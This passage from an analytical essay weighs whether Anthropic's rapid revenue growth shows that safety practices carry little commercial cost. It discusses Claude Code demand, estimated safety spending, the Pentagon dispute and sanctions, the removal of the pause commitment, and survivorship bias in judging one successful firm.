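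A developer could test this explanation directly by training two versions of a model, one with a particular safety method and one without, and giving both to customers for ordinary work. If customers preferred the safer version when both took the same computing power to train, the method would pay for itself. If only Anthropic's version showed this benefit, that would also help explain Anthropic's lead.

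### Coding and good timing

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) credits Anthropic's growth to demand for its models, particularly Claude Code, a programming tool released in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) likewise says the tool let the company overtake OpenAI.

By October 2025, Claude Code had annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion, about a seventh of Anthropic's total. Programming as a whole accounted for a larger share, because start-ups such as Cursor also built coding tools on Claude. Anthropic charged most customers by use, and coding agents use a lot of tokens, so it had built its business around the customers whose spending was about to grow fastest. It was like the travellers in Alchian's story who happened to leave Chicago on the road with petrol stations.

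Claude Code can't explain all of Anthropic's growth, because the company's revenue had already grown more than ninefold in 2024, before the tool existed, though from only $41 million. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump* reports that the company expected its 2025 sales of direct access to its models to be about twice OpenAI's. So Anthropic was already selling well to software developers when demand for coding agents began to grow quickly.

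If coding explains Anthropic's success, a less careful developer with an equally good coding model should do just as well. OpenAI's growth among business customers in the summer of 2026 fits this prediction, since it followed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's growth should also be weaker among customers who do little programming. If safety is the attraction instead, Anthropic should do unusually well with cautious customers, whatever they use AI for. Revenue figures by industry and type of work would help separate the two explanations, but a bank that uses Claude to write code would fit both.

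### Was Anthropic paying much for safety?

The selection argument predicts trouble only for a developer whose safety cost is large compared with its other advantages. Anthropic put safety's share of its research computing at 6%, which suggests that its safety cost was modest. From January to September 2026, it spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. Even if safety had taken 6% of all of that, it would have cost $1.1 billion, or 3.4% of revenue. This estimate leaves out salaries, delays and lost sales, any of which could be larger.

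Anthropic may also have had an advantage that could hide a much larger cost. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach cites the company's internal claim that it earns 2.1 times as much revenue per dollar of computing as its largest rival, but notes that outsiders can't verify it. If the claim is true, Anthropic could give a tenth of its computing to unprofitable safety work and still earn nearly 1.9 times as much per dollar as that rival.

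Anthropic didn't seem to be slowing its releases before its IPO. It launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) describes the launch as a response to OpenAI's momentum. The launch is hardly an example of a company sacrificing sales, though that doesn't mean the model was unsafe.

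The delay Amodei announced in November looks more expensive. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment projects. If the next model would raise revenue by 20%, a six-week delay would cost about 2.3% of a year's revenue, or $1.9 billion at October's rate.

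But the announcement came 11 days after the company listed, so the delay can't have held back the growth in the table. Anthropic's accounts up to September show that it could grow quickly despite whatever its safety policies cost at the time. They can't show how it would have fared with a costlier policy from the beginning. To find out what its policies did cost, outsiders would need its spending on work that customers don't value and its own estimates of the sales it lost through delays and refusals.

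### A customer lost over principle

One refusal had more visible consequences. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, as Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports.

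Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had been worth up to $200 million, about 1% of its third-quarter revenue. The sanctions threatened much more revenue, because military contractors might also have to stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives said in court filings that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, though they had reason to stress the danger because they were asking for the court's help.

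OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said the agreement included similar limits, but the episode still fit the selection argument, because one developer refused and a rival took the customer.

The refusal also won Anthropic admirers, and Claude's app topped Apple's US chart for free apps within days. But new users of a free app bring in little money at first, and subscriptions provided only 17% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

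The courts gave Anthropic partial protection. In March, a federal court in Northern California issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the government's actions were likely unlawful retaliation. But in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the sanction under one of the two laws while it considered the case.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the quarter after the sanctions, so they didn't ruin the company, although the injunction may have limited the damage. The sanctions may still have been expensive. If they reduced revenue by $1 billion that quarter, growth would have been 166% without them, and the accounts wouldn't show the loss.

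The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic would risk a large loss to keep a commitment. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the punishment came from a government rather than from customers or rivals. The refusal was also easy for the public to understand and admire. A company that spends an extra month testing a model for dangers the public hasn't heard of can't expect the same rise in the app charts.

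### Did Anthropic survive by becoming less careful?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which is the clearest sign of imitation. The company argued that stopping alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. That may be right, but we would also expect a careful company to say this if the imitation version is correct.

Anthropic made the change in a quarter when its revenue more than doubled, which suggests that failing sales didn't force it. But the company was still losing money and needed investors to believe that it would keep up. A company can give up a precaution because it expects to fall behind, even if it hasn't yet fallen behind.

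Amodei later joined more than 1,100 people in signing a letter about slowing AI development. According to the AI Daily Brief, the letter argued that competitive pressure prevents any single company or country from slowing down alone. Four months later Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, although no agreement bound its rivals to do the same. So competition didn't prevent a delay of that length, at least for a company in Anthropic's position.

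That position was unusually comfortable. Anthropic had just raised $107 billion, and a few weeks earlier Mowshowitz had judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader can take precautions that it would drop if a rival caught up. So the delay is evidence that Anthropic hadn't simply become like its competitors, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if OpenAI were ahead.

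Dubach thinks Anthropic had already changed by May 2026 from a research laboratory into a frontier company whose research is subject to commercial constraints. Changes in what Anthropic does would be better evidence than changes in its policies or character. The imitation version would be supported if testing time per model and the share of computing used to protect outsiders fell whenever a rival caught up, and weakened if they stayed the same or rose.

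### One firm, chosen for its success

People discuss Anthropic because it succeeded. Looking only at successful firms creates *survivorship bias*, since the traits they share may be just as common among firms that failed.

Suppose a careful start-up has a 10% chance of great success if safety is commercially harmless and a 5% chance if safety is a serious handicap, and an observer thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. If the observer picks one start-up in advance and it succeeds, the probability that safety is harmless rises to 67%. If the observer instead looks back over 20 independent start-ups of this kind and finds that at least one succeeded, the probability rises only to 58%.

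Few frontier developers have presented themselves as safety-focused, so this bias may be small. With five start-ups instead of 20, the probability would be 64%. Vox also profiled Anthropic as a safety-first company in 2023, long before Anthropic overtook OpenAI. But even if the observer had chosen one company without any bias, they would still have to allow a one-in-three chance that safety is a serious handicap.

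Anthropic also differs from other developers in many ways besides its attitude to safety. Its founders had built leading models at OpenAI, its backers sell computing power, and it focused early on business customers. Any of these advantages could outweigh a safety cost. A growth gap of 0.04 since the start of 2025 would have left it with $81 billion in annualised revenue instead of about $87 billion, a difference far too small to notice in such rapid growth.

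Anthropic may also be careful because it is successful. A company with $107 billion in new money can afford to move 100 researchers to alignment work, whereas a struggling one may not be able to spare ten. Comparing rich, careful companies with poor, careless ones would then make safety look profitable even if it reduced profits.

Researchers could run a fairer test by listing every developer that tried to train large models in, say, 2021, recording each one's safety practices at the time, and following all of them, including those that closed. They could also study safety burdens that companies didn't choose, such as a court order that delays one developer's model but not its rivals', because a company that chooses when to delay can wait until it is able to withstand one.
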